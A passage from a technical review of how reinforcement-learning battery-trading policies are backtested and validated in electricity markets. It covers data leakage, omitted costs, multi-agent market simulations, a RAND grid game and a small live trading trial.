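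The split by date matters because neighbouring days resemble each other. If a researcher shuffles the days before dividing them into training and test sets, a Tuesday in the test set can fall between a Monday and a Wednesday that the policy has trained on. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of automated trading in financial markets, lists shuffled data among the common ways in which future information enters a test. Another is the centred moving average, which smooths each price using later prices as well as earlier ones.

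A backtest can be too easy even when the training days come before the test days in each month. *Multi-market value-stacking* (2026), a study of a 10 MW Belgian battery, uses the first 20 days of each month of 2022 for training, the next five for validation and the rest for testing. The test days therefore have similar fuel prices and seasonal conditions to the training days from the same month. If a single policy learns from all twelve months, it has also trained on most of February to December before it is tested on late January. This split tests how a policy handles new days under market conditions similar to those in its training data, but it cannot detect a weakness that would appear the following year.

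### How one leaked price inflates profit

Suppose the battery from the running example buys 10 MWh every night at €80 per MWh, and the evening price is €120 or €60 per MWh with equal probability. The battery delivers 9.025 MWh, so the trade earns €283 when the price is €120 and loses €258.50 when it is €60. A policy that trades every day makes €12.25 a day on average.

Now suppose someone shifts a table by one row, so the column for yesterday evening's price holds the coming evening's price. The policy learns to trade only when this column shows €120. It avoids every loss, and the backtest shows an average of €141.50 a day, nearly twelve times the figure without this error.

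The leak also makes the live policy worse. In the live market, the column actually holds yesterday's price, which in this example has no relation to today's. The policy therefore trades on a random half of the days and earns about €6 a day, half what it would earn by trading every day.

Real leaks are harder to notice than a shifted table. In *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, Alfalah (2026) examined 128,656 weather-driven forecasts of British wind power, solar power and demand from 2022 to 2026. Archives label each forecast with the time its weather model started running, but traders receive it hours later. A researcher who picks the latest forecast with a label earlier than the deadline may therefore get one that traders had not yet received.

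A backtest can easily use a weather forecast that had not been published when the auction closed. The 06:00 forecast from the American weather model GFS typically reaches clients 3.6 hours later, at about 09:36 Universal Time. Britain's day-ahead auction closes at 09:50 Universal Time in winter and 08:50 in summer. The obvious query returned an unpublished GFS forecast on 0.6% of days in winter and 99.8% of days in summer. For six of the ten weather-model configurations, it did so on more than 99% of all days at one of the two auctions in the study.

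The leaked forecasts' apparent gain in accuracy ranged from −9% to +24%, depending on the variable, model, auction and season, so a researcher cannot correct for the leak by deducting a standard percentage. Alfalah measured forecast accuracy rather than trading profit, so the effect on a policy's earnings remains unknown.

Selecting forecasts by publication time removes most of the problem. However, the provider keeps updating a forecast for up to a few hours after it first appears, and the archive stores only the final values. Alfalah's strictest rule accepts a forecast only if its values were final before the deadline, which may discard information that traders had. The delays also change. The 06:00 forecast from the German model ICON took 2.68 hours to appear in late 2021 and 3.20 hours in the second half of 2026, so it now misses the summer deadline it used to meet. A policy trained on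 the earlier years would have to trade on a forecast six hours older than the ones it learned from.

A related error is to let a trader in a backtest buy at the price that triggered its decision instead of the next available one, which can make an unusable strategy look profitable. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026), a paper on financial backtests, cites work on this error.

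### What most market models omit

Batteries in Europe can trade in several markets, but most backtests simplify this. Miskiw, Ludwig and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier models in *Continuous Intraday Trading* and found that many ignore continuous intraday trading or replace it with one or a few auctions. Several studies of learned policies give the agent future prices that it would not know in real trading, and some use outdated market data. In a backtest without transaction costs, an algorithm also trades on any price difference, however small.

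The Karlsruhe model first bids in the German day-ahead auction. It uses the result of an Austrian auction that closes earlier as its price forecast, which a real trader could also do. It then trades intraday with an existing algorithm called rolling intrinsic, which divides the trading period into blocks of time. In each block, the algorithm finds the most profitable set of trades at current prices, given the trades already made, and never speculates on future prices. Each intraday trade costs €0.10 per MWh. The table shows profits for November and December 2020.

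| Strategy | Profit |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead only | €1,419 |
| Intraday only | €4,920 |
| Optimised day-ahead bids, then intraday | €4,860 |
| Learned day-ahead bids, then intraday | €4,572 |

The learned policy, which was meant to leave room in the battery for profitable intraday trades, earned 6% less than day-ahead bids that ignored the intraday market. Earlier optimisation studies reported gains of up to 28% from coordinating the markets, but Miskiw and colleagues point out that these studies used artificial prices and included other sources of income. The earlier studies also let the battery buy in one market and sell later in another, which is profitable but risky. The Karlsruhe results include days the policy trained on, so unfamiliar prices probably do not explain the shortfall.

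Even this model leaves out some costs. It represents battery wear only by a limit on daily cycles, and its fee of €0.10 per MWh is far below common estimates of the cost of wear. *Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025), another German backtest across three market segments, leaves out all taxes and levies. It also finds that the share of revenue from each segment changes a lot from year to year, so results from a model with only one segment can be a poor guide to how good a year was.

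### Two earlier tests

Lepak and Wawrzyński's Polish study is an early example of a backtest with separate training, validation and test periods. It simulates 100 households with solar panels, wind turbines and a 2 MWh battery. In the test year 2019, Lepak and Wawrzyński compare the following incomes, in zlotys:

| Strategy | Income in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Learned policy with weather forecasts | 60,027 |
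| Learned policy without weather forecasts | 56,007 |
| Surplus energy valued at each day's average price | 46,214 |
| Rule with adjustable prices and volumes for each hour | 43,898 |
| Timing rule | 37,179 |

The study's artificial weather forecasts, described in the theory section, contain information about the future that no trader had. The policy in the second row does not use them and still beats the average-price reference by 21%, so its success does not depend on that information.

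The paper does not compare the policy with MPC or with perfect foresight, so it is unclear how much of the available profit the policy earned. Lepak and Wawrzyński also leave out fees because they consider them independent of the strategy. But their description of the market includes a fee on turnover, which would increase with the amount a policy trades.

The learning algorithm mattered more than the weather data. The A2C algorithm produced the best policies. With the same prices and form of bids, soft actor-critic (SAC) lost 1,448 zlotys on average, with large losses in some runs. A good or bad result from one algorithm is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

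Ju and Crozier (2024), in *Learning a Local Trading Strategy*, simulated a 400 MWh battery beside solar farms of different sizes at three locations in California. They trained a deep Q-learning policy on about 12 weeks of prices and tested it on the following week, once in winter and once in summer, with ten random seeds. On average, it earned 61% of the profit of an approximate optimum with perfect foresight. The table shows average profits for one location, in thousands of dollars.

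| Season and solar farm | No battery | Learned policy | Rule | MPC | Approximate optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, none | 0 | 101 | 123 | −89 | 255 |
| Winter, large | 177 | 315 | 297 | 76 | 432 |
| Summer, none | 0 | −19 | −13 | 30 | 85 |
| Summer, large | 158 | 212 | 157 | 200 | 255 |

With a solar farm, the policy's share of the optimum includes income from solar power that could be earned without the battery. In summer with a large solar farm, the policy earns 83% of the optimum, but selling all the solar power immediately, without a battery, earns 62%. The battery could have added $97,000, and the policy added $54,000, or 56% of that. With no solar farm, the same kind of policy lost money in summer. An owner deciding how to run the battery needs the share of the profit the battery could have added, which is lower than the share of the optimum in every row with solar power.

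The test weeks are also short. If a battery's daily profit has a standard deviation of €600, as in the theory section's example, a one-week average has a standard error of €227 a day. Averaging over the ten seeds does not reduce this error, because all ten are tested on the same week. Ju and Crozier also leave out battery wear, and this omission favours whichever controller trades most. MPC did badly in winter because it relied on price forecasts from a neural network that predicted winter prices poorly.

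### A policy that failed on its own training data

A backtest can reveal that a policy never learned its task. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (Hussain, Samar and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 200 kWh battery at a commercial site in Portugal with solar panels, using quarter-hourly measurements from all of 2023. Electricity cost €0.09 per kWh at night and €0.20 at peak times, under a fixed tariff.

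| Controller | Saving compared with no battery |
|---|---|
| Optimisation with perfect foresight | €7,733.70 |
| MPC | €7,675.47 |
| Learned policy (SAC) | −€1,283.55 |

Model predictive control (MPC) came within €58.23 of the full optimisation, although it planned only once a day and assumed that each day's consumption and solar output would match the previous day's. The learned policy did worse than leaving the battery idle.

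Hussain and colleagues trained and tested the policy on the same year, so this was not a failure of transfer. The 500,000 training steps covered the data about 14 times, which means the policy had already trained on every day of its test. They attribute the result to missing forecasts, too little training and a reward that covers only immediate costs. MPC had the previous day's full profile, while the policy observed only current consumption and solar output, the time and the tariff. But the time and the tariff are enough to learn to charge at night and discharge at peak times, so missing forecasts cannot fully explain why the policy did worse than an idle battery.

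The result for MPC is also specific to this case, because the tariff was known in advance and MPC had to predict only consumption and sunshine. In a market, it would have to predict prices too, and having to do so made it lose money in Ju and Crozier's winter tests.

The published savings in euros are also unreliable. The paper reports that €7,733.70 is 24.6% of the bill without a battery, which implies a bill of about €31,400. But the site consumed 143.8 MWh, which would have cost only €28,760 even if the site had no solar panels and bought every unit at the peak price. At least one of these figures must be wrong, though the learned policy may well still rank poorly after a correction.

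### New years and new price zones

Electricity prices can change so much that a policy's training data no longer resemble the market. *Multi-Region Optimal Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2026) calculates the yearly profit of a 1 MWh battery at the Belgian end of a power cable to Britain. It was €12,465 in 2020, €95,545 in 2022 and €33,654 in 2023. A policy trained on 2020 prices would have traded in 2022 in a market where the battery could earn almost eight times as much, and one trained on 2022 prices would have traded in a much calmer market a year later.

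*State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests which inputs help a policy cope with such changes. Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet simulate a pumped-storage reservoir that holds about 8 MWh and loses 28% of the energy in each round trip. They train policies on Belgian day-ahead prices from 2007 to 2009, choose the best versions using 2010–2011 prices, and test those on prices from 2012 to 2025. They also test the policies on 39 other European price zones without retraining.

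*State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares three kinds of input. Absolute inputs give the price in euros, the hour and the day of the week. Relative inputs place the current price within the range of recent prices. Forecast inputs give estimates for the next 24 hours. The baseline rule buys when the price is at or below the 16th percentile of the previous 34 hours' prices and sells when it is at or above the 68th. The table gives profits as percentages of the optimal profit with perfect foresight.

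| Inputs | 2010–2011 | 2012–2025 | Median of 39 other zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 49.7 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| Absolute | 78.9 | 28.8 | 5.7 |
| Relative | 26.7 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Forecast | 54.9 | 33.4 | 26.8 |
| Absolute and relative | 81.5 | 49.9 | 39.8 |
| All three | 85.3 | 55.6 | 47.5 |

The policy with only absolute inputs did fail on transfer. It beat the rule by 29 percentage points in 2010–2011 but trailed it by 9 points in the later period. A likely reason is that it learned fixed price thresholds. A policy that has learned that €100 is expensive will try to sell in nearly every hour of an energy crisis, and the reservoir will stay empty.

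Relative inputs adapt to the new price level but don't show how large price differences are, so a difference of €3 in a calm week can look like a difference of €100 in a volatile one. With this reservoir's losses, the selling price has to exceed the buying price by 39% before a trade makes a profit, so a policy that cannot observe the size of the difference will make many losing trades. This may explain the results in Norway, where prices vary little within a day and both the rule and the policy with relative inputs lost money in all five zones.

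The policy with all three inputs still beat the rule, but its lead shrank from 36 points to 18. It beat the rule in about 38 of the 39 other zones. Its share of the optimum fell by 30 points, but the researchers deliberately did not retrain it, and an owner would do so at some point in 14 years.

In the backtest, the agent sees each hour's day-ahead price and then trades at that price. A real trader has to submit bids for the whole day before the auction sets any prices. The rule and the policies all have this advantage, so it probably affects their profits more than their ranking.

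### When price differences shrink

Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*, test a battery policy when price differences shrink, the opposite of what happens in an energy crisis. They train the policy for a 10 MWh battery on New York prices from 2018 and 2019, and choose the version that performs best on data from January 2020. They then test it on one period before the pandemic lockdown and one during it. In the lockdown period, the average difference between high and low prices within 24 hours fell to 27.8% of its level in the training data.

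They charge every controller $10 for each MWh that goes into or out of the battery, as a rough estimate of wear. The table gives average profits in dollars per two-week window. The last column adds the wear charge back to show what a backtest without it would have reported.

| Controller | February–March | April–June | MWh traded, April–June | April–June before wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle battery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
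| Threshold rule | −245 | −259 | 33.5 | 76 |
| MPC that ignores wear | −400 | −686 | 77.1 | 86 |
| MPC that includes wear | 37 | 23 | 2.7 | 50 |
| Learned policy | 31 | 18 | 2.2 | 40 |

Leaving out battery wear would have reversed the ranking. The version of MPC that ignores wear would have come first, although it loses the most money once the owner pays for the damage. The $10 charge for wear is an unvalidated estimate, so finding the correct ranking would require measuring the cost of wear on the battery.

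The learned policy earned $6 less than the better MPC before the lockdown and $5 less during it, so it did not fall further behind when price differences shrank. The $5 gap is also smaller than the standard deviation across the policy's five training runs, which was about $10. The policy was at best equal to MPC before the lockdown, and it transferred to the lockdown period about as well as MPC did.

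The policy stayed profitable mainly by trading very little. In two weeks, it moved 2.2 MWh in and out of a 10 MWh battery, which may be the right decision when few trades cover their cost. The test therefore shows that the policy can identify a poor market, but gives little evidence of how it would trade in a good one.

Replacing the forecasts with simpler ones that carry recent values forward did more harm. In the second period, the policy's profit fell by about half, from about $18 to $9 per week, and MPC's fell by about a quarter, from $23 to $17. These figures come from separate one-week windows, so they are not comparable with those in the table. A company that changes its forecast provider should therefore repeat the backtest, even if the market has not changed.

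### Erratic actions in rare situations

A policy can earn a good total profit despite making senseless decisions. Karimi Madahi and his co-authors at Ghent University noticed this in policies for imbalance arbitrage, in which a battery deliberately deviates from its schedule to profit from the imbalance price. Their agent decides every two minutes whether to charge, wait or discharge. It observes the time, the month, the stored energy and a provisional price for the current quarter-hour, because the final price is known only when the quarter-hour ends. A backtest that supplied the final price earlier would give the agent valuable information that it wouldn't have in the real market.

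*Control Policy Correction Framework for Reinforcement Learning-based Energy Arbitrage Strategies* (Karimi Madahi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024) reports that learned policies can take surprising actions in situations that were rare during training. For example, with the same stored energy at the same time of day, a policy might charge at €50 per MWh, discharge at €45 and charge again at €40. If such prices are rare at that hour, the mistake hardly affects a year's profit, but it becomes expensive when the market changes and they become common.

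They correct the policy after training with a method called knowledge distillation:

1. The original policy, or teacher, learns to maximise profit without further restrictions.
2. A second neural network, the student, learns to imitate the teacher. It learns from the teacher's preferences among all three actions, which contain more information than the chosen action alone.
3. An optimisation layer in the student forces its decisions to satisfy rules that follow human intuition. One such rule could be that a lower price must never make the battery less willing to charge.

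The owner can change the rules without retraining the teacher. This is useful because trading companies differ in how much risk they accept, and this market has no clear line between a poor action and a dangerous one. Karimi Madahi and colleagues evaluated the method on Belgian imbalance prices from 2023 and ran it on a real battery.

The correction makes the policy consistent but not necessarily profitable. Charging below €40 and charging below €60 both satisfy the rule about lower prices, though one of them may lose money. The student policy will also lose any surprising action that was right. Engineers can look for erratic actions without distillation by listing the policy's decisions over a grid of prices and charge levels, including combinations that never occurred in the record.

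### What recorded prices leave out

Replaying past prices assumes that the policy's own trades leave those prices unchanged. Karimi Madahi and colleagues build this assumption into their model, where the next provisional price does not depend on whether the battery charges or discharges. *Algorithmic trading of real-time electricity with machine learning* (Natarajan Ganesh and Bunn, 2024) also used past prices to test learning agents in the British imbalance market, for a battery, a gas generator and a trader without any plant. Imbalance prices depend on the gap between supply and demand at that moment, and a large enough battery changes that gap.

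Backtests also rely on assumptions about which orders would have been filled. In the day-ahead auction, a small trader can be almost certain to sell by offering at the lowest price allowed, and will still receive the same market price as other sellers. Continuous trading offers no such guarantee. Miskiw and colleagues assume that an order is filled at the average price of its time block if that block contains at least ten recorded trades. But even in such a block, one more order at that price might not have been filled.

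A backtest that assumes every sell order is filled can overstate income, because these orders tend to go unfilled when prices fall. Suppose the battery offers its 9.025 MWh at €100 per MWh. On half of the days, the price rises to €110 and a buyer takes the offer. On the other half, the price falls to €80 and the owner has to sell at that price instead. The owner receives €90 per MWh on average, so a backtest that fills every order at €100 overstates income by an average of about €90 a day. Recorded trades alone cannot correct this, because they do not include the offers that nobody accepted.

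Backtests also leave out rivals' responses. Miskiw and colleagues warn that traders who adopt the same strategy could change market outcomes and reduce each other's profits. Their backtest uses prices from 2020. German grid operators have received requests to connect 161 GW of batteries, none of which could trade then.

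## Markets that react: rival traders, price impact and operators' decisions

Backtests leave out how the market reacts to a trader's bids. Researchers can study these reactions in a simulated market, where several agents learn at once and every bid can move the price. They can also trade with a real battery and compare its earnings with those from a backtest. Most of the published evidence comes from simulated markets.

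### How a simulated market sets a price

*ASSUME* (Harder, Miskiw and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software for simulating electricity markets. Power stations, storage units and consumers each have a bidding strategy, which can be a fixed rule, an optimisation or a learned policy. The simulated market can clear their bids using pay-as-clear, the single-price method of the day-ahead auction, or pay-as-bid, in which each accepted seller receives the price it asked for.

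Suppose buyers need 900 MWh in a certain hour. Wind farms offer 400 MWh at €0 and a coal plant offers 300 MWh at €60 per MWh. Two gas plants can supply 300 MWh each, plant A at a cost of €90 per MWh and plant B at €110. If everyone bids at cost, pay-as-clear works like this:

1. The model sorts the offers from cheapest to dearest.
2. It accepts offers until they add up to 900 MWh, which takes all the wind and coal power and 200 MWh from plant A.
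3. The last accepted offer sets the price, so every accepted seller receives €90 per MWh. Plant B sells nothing.

Plant A makes no profit at €90, so it has a reason to bid higher. How much higher depends on plant B's bid. If B bids €140, A can bid €139, still sell its 200 MWh and make a profit of €9,800. Every other seller also receives the higher price. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020) uses a model of the British market with 60 generating companies to investigate whether large companies, or groups of them, can raise prices because of their size.

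Such models were designed mainly for people who write market rules. Harder, Qussous and Weidlich's *Fit for purpose* (2023) varies the number and size of the learning agents and reports that the method can diagnose market manipulation. A regulator can therefore look for loopholes before a new rule takes effect. But a company that uses the same model to train a bidding agent for a real market has to check where the agent's profit comes from, because the regulator may prohibit the agent's strategy.

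### Why each agent's environment keeps changing

Plant B sells nothing at €140, so its learning algorithm will try lower bids. Once B bids €120, A can no longer sell at €139 and earns nothing. A's record of earning €9,800 with that bid is accurate, but it comes from when B was bidding €140.

In general, let $a_i$ be the bid of agent $i$, $a_{-i}$ the bids of all its rivals and $\pi_{-i}$ their policies. The probability of the next state, as agent $i$ experiences it, is

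$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The last factor contains the market's rules, which stay the same, but $P_i$ changes whenever the rivals' policies change. Single-agent reinforcement learning assumes a fixed transition function, so its convergence guarantees no longer apply.

ASSUME deals with this through centralised training and decentralised execution. During training, a neural network called the critic rates each agent's bids using the observations and bids of all agents. Given these bids, it needs only the last factor in the formula, which doesn't change as the rivals learn. Each agent's policy chooses bids using only that agent's own information, so it can run without the critic after training. Harder and colleagues report simulations with more than 150 learning agents. A literature review in *Assessing Long-Term Electricity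 Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025) cites a day-ahead study in which this approach was more computationally efficient than training each agent independently.

A real trader can't see its rivals' bids, so this kind of training works only in a simulator. It also prepares a policy only for the rivals it trained with. If the simulated plant B settled on bidding €120, plant A's policy will still bid about €119 in the real market, and it will sell nothing if the real plant B bids €112. A designer can test for this weakness by freezing the finished policy and training new rivals against it. The drop in profit shows how much the policy depended on the original rivals, although the new rivals are still simulated.

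### Many storage units with the same forecast

Fixed strategies can fail badly when many traders use them. Harder and colleagues describe an "avalanche effect" in which storage units that rely on similar price forecasts all charge in the same cheap hours and discharge in the same expensive ones, moving prices against themselves. In an earlier study, whose method is now part of ASSUME, units that followed a fixed rule or optimised their trades against a forecast lost money. Units that learned while competing with each other developed different strategies and made a profit.

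Such losses can be calculated for the example market in the theory section, where a battery with no energy losses buys at €40 and sells at €100, and each MWh traded moves both prices by €1 against the trader. A battery on its own earns most by trading 15 MWh. The table shows what happens when more owners install identical batteries. In the second column, they all keep the policy that was best for a single battery. In the other columns, each battery trades the volume that is best for it given what the others trade.

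| Batteries | Profit each if all trade 15 MWh | Volume each after adapting | Profit each after adapting | Remaining price difference per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €450 | 15 MWh | €450 | €30 |
| 2 | €0 | 10 MWh | €200 | €20 |
| 3 | −€450 | 7.5 MWh | €112.50 | €15 |
| 10 | −€3,600 | 2.7 MWh | €15 | €5.50 |

The policy that was optimal for one battery earns nothing when a second battery copies it. If the batteries adapt their policies, they avoid losses, but profits still fall. Ten adapted batteries together earn about €149, a third of what the first one earned alone.

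In the storage study, reinforcement learning did better than the simpler controllers because the market reacted. But the learning agents had trained with the rivals they would later face. If several owners install a policy trained alone on recorded prices, they may get the same avalanche as with a fixed rule.

### Checking a simulated market against real prices

A simulated market is of little use for predicting how a live policy will perform unless it resembles the real one. Researchers usually check this by feeding the model historical data on demand, fuel prices, wind and sunshine, then comparing its prices with the recorded ones. Qussous, Harder and Weidlich used an earlier model with fixed bidding rules to reproduce German EPEX SPOT prices for 2016 to 2019, with an average error of €8 per MWh. Their model also produced realistic negative prices, although their frequency depended on the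 input data. The 2025 literature review describes ASSUME's simulated prices as similar to real German ones.

A model's average price error is a poor guide to the error in a battery's simulated profit, because profit depends on the difference between prices. The running example's battery makes €683 from prices of €40 and €120 per MWh. Two models can both have an average error of €8 per MWh and give different profits for this battery. If a model's prices are €8 too high in both periods, the simulated profit is €675, which is nearly right. If its night price is €8 too high and its evening price €8 too low, the simulated profit is €531, or 22% too low.

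A model can also reproduce the market's overall results but misestimate individual profits. Harder and colleagues cite a study of block orders, which offer several hours as a package, and linked orders, which depend on other orders. Including them in the simulation had little effect on the market as a whole but a significant effect on which units ran and how much each earned. If a model omitted these orders, comparing its prices with real ones would probably not reveal the omission, but a bidding agent trained in it would learn from the wrong profits.

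Modellers can also check one market model against another. A study cited by Harder and colleagues ran ASSUME alongside AMIRIS and found that both came close to the benchmark results, though two models can still share an error.

Another check compares the learned bids with bids from a bi-level optimisation. The outer problem chooses one company's bids to maximise its profit, and the inner problem clears the market for each choice, which gives the company's best response to its rivals' bids. *How Satisfactory Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods Simulate Electricity Market Dynamics?* (2024) uses this benchmark and also applies its method to a case with 150 power plants. Harder and colleagues report that the comparison confirmed that reinforcement learning is effective in complex markets, but also identified areas for improvement. The benchmark only measures how far the learned bids are from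 the optimum in the simulated market.

Validation methods are still developing, and *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) proposes a further way to assess simulations with learning agents. Battery owners most need to know how rivals would respond to a change that hasn't happened yet, which is also the hardest part of a simulation to validate. A model that reproduces the prices of 2016 to 2019 may still be wrong about a market with many more batteries. Harder and colleagues state that ASSUME is a research tool and that users must interpret its results within the specific data and scenario they have chosen.

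### RAND's simulations of a grid with more AI

Rivals can also affect a policy through the physical balance of supply and demand. RAND, an American research organisation, reported in a popular article that a simulated grid began to perform worse as more operators used AI. The result comes from a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), which has not been formally peer reviewed. The paper adapts a mathematical game published by Wang and colleagues in 2020. The "operators" in this game are companies that generate power or buy it for groups of consumers, not system operators.

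The researchers measure the grid's performance by a quantity that they call social welfare:

$$\phi = \text{consumers' benefit} - \text{generation cost} - \lambda\,\lvert\text{demand} + \text{losses} - \text{generation}\rvert.$$

The factor $\lambda$ is large, so an imbalance between generation and demand is expensive. At each step, the program picks one operator at random and lets it change how much power it generates or buys. Some operators are cut off from the communication network and have to keep their old plan. The chosen operator picks option $a$ with the probability

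$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the operator's payoff. A larger $T$ makes the best option more likely, but every option has some chance.

Tapia and colleagues model AI as giving operators one of four advantages: they act more often, they are half as likely to lose communication, they choose the best option more reliably, or they can consider every possible option while operators without AI consider only those close to their current plan. The researchers tested each advantage with 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI users among the generators and the same number among the buyers. They also tested AI use in only one of the two groups. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each combination.

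Performance fell only with the wider choice of options. With few AI users, welfare rose towards its maximum, which is close to zero on the model's scale. With three in each group, it reached that maximum fairly quickly and remained relatively stable. With six or more in each group, a growing number of runs fell from the maximum towards a much worse state, at around −4.5 million, and runs that reached that state did not recover.

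The cause is the randomness in operators' choices. Suppose an operator's payoff falls by one for each MW it moves away from the best plan, and $T$ is 1. An operator that can choose any whole number of MW will miss the best plan by more than 2 MW in about 7% of its turns, while one that is already at the best plan and can move by at most 2 MW never will. The next operator may be unable to correct a large error because it is the wrong type of operator, has reached its own limits or makes an error too.

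The result depends heavily on the choice rule. If $T$ is 2 in the same example, errors of more than 2 MW occur in only 0.4% of turns. The AI users in the simulation choose at random from a longer list, with better options more likely. They do not learn from experience and are not trained reinforcement learning policies. A trained policy could make fewer large errors than this rule, or make them more systematically.

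In the original game, every operator could choose from all the options. Tapia and colleagues let AI users keep this freedom but limited the size of everyone else's moves, so adding AI users can also be described as removing limits. When they limited the AI users as well, the runs settled at about −970,000, which was far better than the bad state but worse than the roughly −15,000 reached in runs with very few AI users. The simulations are therefore evidence that limiting the size of each move can stabilise this game, and that giving a few operators more freedom may improve the outcome.

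The researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the original game. Their version already had both the bad state and the good one before they modelled any differences between operators. The model also does not explicitly represent overloaded lines or cascading failures. The popular article adds the explanation that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but this is not in the model, where these operators only have fewer options.

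The finding suggests that designers could test a learned grid or market policy by running many copies of it together and adding more until the system becomes unstable. Single-agent simulators cannot run this test. The number at which RAND's game became unstable should not be used to estimate the number for a real grid.

### A live trial that earned €23.50

A live trial includes the rivals, the system operator and the hardware, so nobody has to model them. *Arbitrage in Electricity Markets using AI and Photo-Voltaic Battery Energy Storage Systems* (Schut, 2021), a master's thesis at Leiden University, reports a live trial in the Dutch imbalance market. It used a 15 kWh battery connected to the grid through an inverter rated at 10 kW.

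The trial used a price forecast and a fixed trading rule, not reinforcement learning. A neural network trained on past data predicted the imbalance price from the first five minutes of market information in each quarter-hour. The rule charged the battery if the predicted price was at most 60% of the day-ahead price and discharged it if the predicted price was at least 140% of the day-ahead price. The trial is therefore evidence about moving from a backtest to live trading, which a learned policy would also have to do, but not about reinforcement learning itself.

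| | Backtest, 2020 | Live, July 2021 | Live, August–September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One year | 4.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Profit | €521 | €9.63 | €13.87 |
| Profit per year at the same rate | €521 | €818 | €723 |
| Average forecast error per MWh | €20.93 | €48.81 | €40.23 |

In the live trial, the battery earned €23.50 in 11.3 days, a higher rate than in the backtest, even though the forecasts were about half as accurate. Schut attributes this to more frequent extreme prices, which increase forecast errors but also make each correct trade more profitable. With perfect forecasts, the same rule would have earned €705 in 2020, less than the live trial's yearly rate. The higher profit therefore probably reflects prices during the trial more than the quality of the trading.

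Schut compared the live earnings only with the backtest for 2020. To show whether the forecasts improved earnings, Schut would have needed to calculate what a simple rule would have earned on the same 11 days. The backtest also had a slight advantage, because Schut used the 2020 results to choose this version of the strategy from several.

The battery often charged at no more than 6 kW instead of the 10 kW assumed in the simulation, so it took in 1.5 kWh per quarter-hour instead of 2.5 kWh. This is an error in the storage equation, the part of a simulator that designers usually treat as known. The slower charging may have cost little in the first period, because low prices often lasted for several quarter-hours, so the battery could keep charging. In the second period, the battery was often nearly empty, and Schut concludes that more charging power would have helped.

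Other problems came from the software. When prices were extremely high, the reported charge level sometimes jumped, which made the program stop discharging within a minute. A licensing problem at an outside platform also kept trading signals from reaching the inverter, which cut the trial short. None of these faults would show up in a backtest that assumes every command reaches the battery and every reading is correct.

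There appear to be few published trials that report the duration, size, earnings and comparator for a reinforcement learning policy trading real money. Karimi Madahi and colleagues ran a policy on a physical battery, which tests whether the equipment can follow the policy's commands. To show that the policy makes money, a trial also needs settled market payments and a baseline for the same days.

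### Shared signals, rejected offers and narrower spreads

Live markets operate in ways that cast doubt on several common simulator assumptions, but this doubt does not come from measured failures of reinforcement learning agents.

Training on replayed imbalance prices may mislead a policy where the system operator allows passive balancing, as TenneT does, because many batteries can respond to the same published price and together change it. Suppose the grid is short of 100 MW and the provisional price is €300 per MWh. Ten 20 MW batteries respond by discharging at full power, which turns the shortage into a 100 MW surplus. If the final price is −€50 per MWh, each battery has delivered 5 MWh in the quarter-hour and its owner owes €250 instead of receiving €1,500. All ten owners would have done better at half power, but none could know how many other batteries would respond.

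A quarter-hour can have two imbalance prices, one for parties that take energy from the grid and one for parties that feed it in. Schut's model forecast their average, but the two prices differed greatly in rare cases during the live trial. A simulator with a single price per quarter-hour leaves out this risk, so a policy trained in it may trade without allowing for the gap when the prices diverge.

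Simulators of balancing markets often assume that the system operator accepts the cheapest offers first. Real operators may pass over a cheap offer from a battery, for example because the battery is on the wrong side of a congested line or because staff find it quicker to instruct one large power station than twenty small batteries. ASSUME can represent part of this because it includes re-dispatch, in which the system operator changes the output of individual plants to relieve lines. In one simulated study, 24 steel plants offered to shift their electricity use for re-dispatch, and the market accepted up to 88% of what they offered. That figure depends on the modelled grid and power stations.

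A rejected offer affects later trades as well as the income from the current one. Suppose a battery holding 9 MWh offers all of it at €110 per MWh. The simulator accepts the offer, adds €990 to the profit and continues with an empty battery. The real battery earns nothing and is still full, so it can't buy the cheap power that the policy had scheduled for an hour later. If the simulator never rejects such offers, the policy isn't trained to recover from a rejection. A designer can add random rejections during training, but needs the system operator's records to know how often real rejections happen and whether they cluster at certain hours or places.

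Simulators also tend to assume that future price differences will resemble past ones, but new batteries can narrow them, as the table of identical batteries shows. They can also saturate the market for services that system operators buy to keep the grid stable. If an operator needs 600 MW of a service and batteries can provide 1,200 MW, half the battery capacity will go unsold, however well each battery bids.

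In *Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Battery Trading Across Day-Ahead and Intraday Markets*, Flaschel, Miskiw and colleagues expect this kind of saturation to move battery revenues towards wholesale trading. They tested a learned policy on German data from 2019 to 2025. The policy chooses day-ahead trades, and the rolling intrinsic algorithm from the Karlsruhe backtest then trades intraday. Unlike in that backtest, the battery can carry an open position from one market to the next. The day-ahead decision pays off only after intraday trading, so the researchers adjust the reward by estimating what other decisions would have earned.

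The policy learned to leave room for intraday trades, but its profits improved only slightly. Flaschel and colleagues also found that coordinated strategies were harder to learn in recent years, when more intraday trading reduced the differences in profit between strategies. The policy's advantage over a baseline can therefore shrink even if it trades as well as before. These results are preliminary and come from a backtest. Neither this backtest nor the earlier one on New York's shrunken spreads can measure how much a policy's own entry would narrow price differences further.

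### Why trading losses seldom become public

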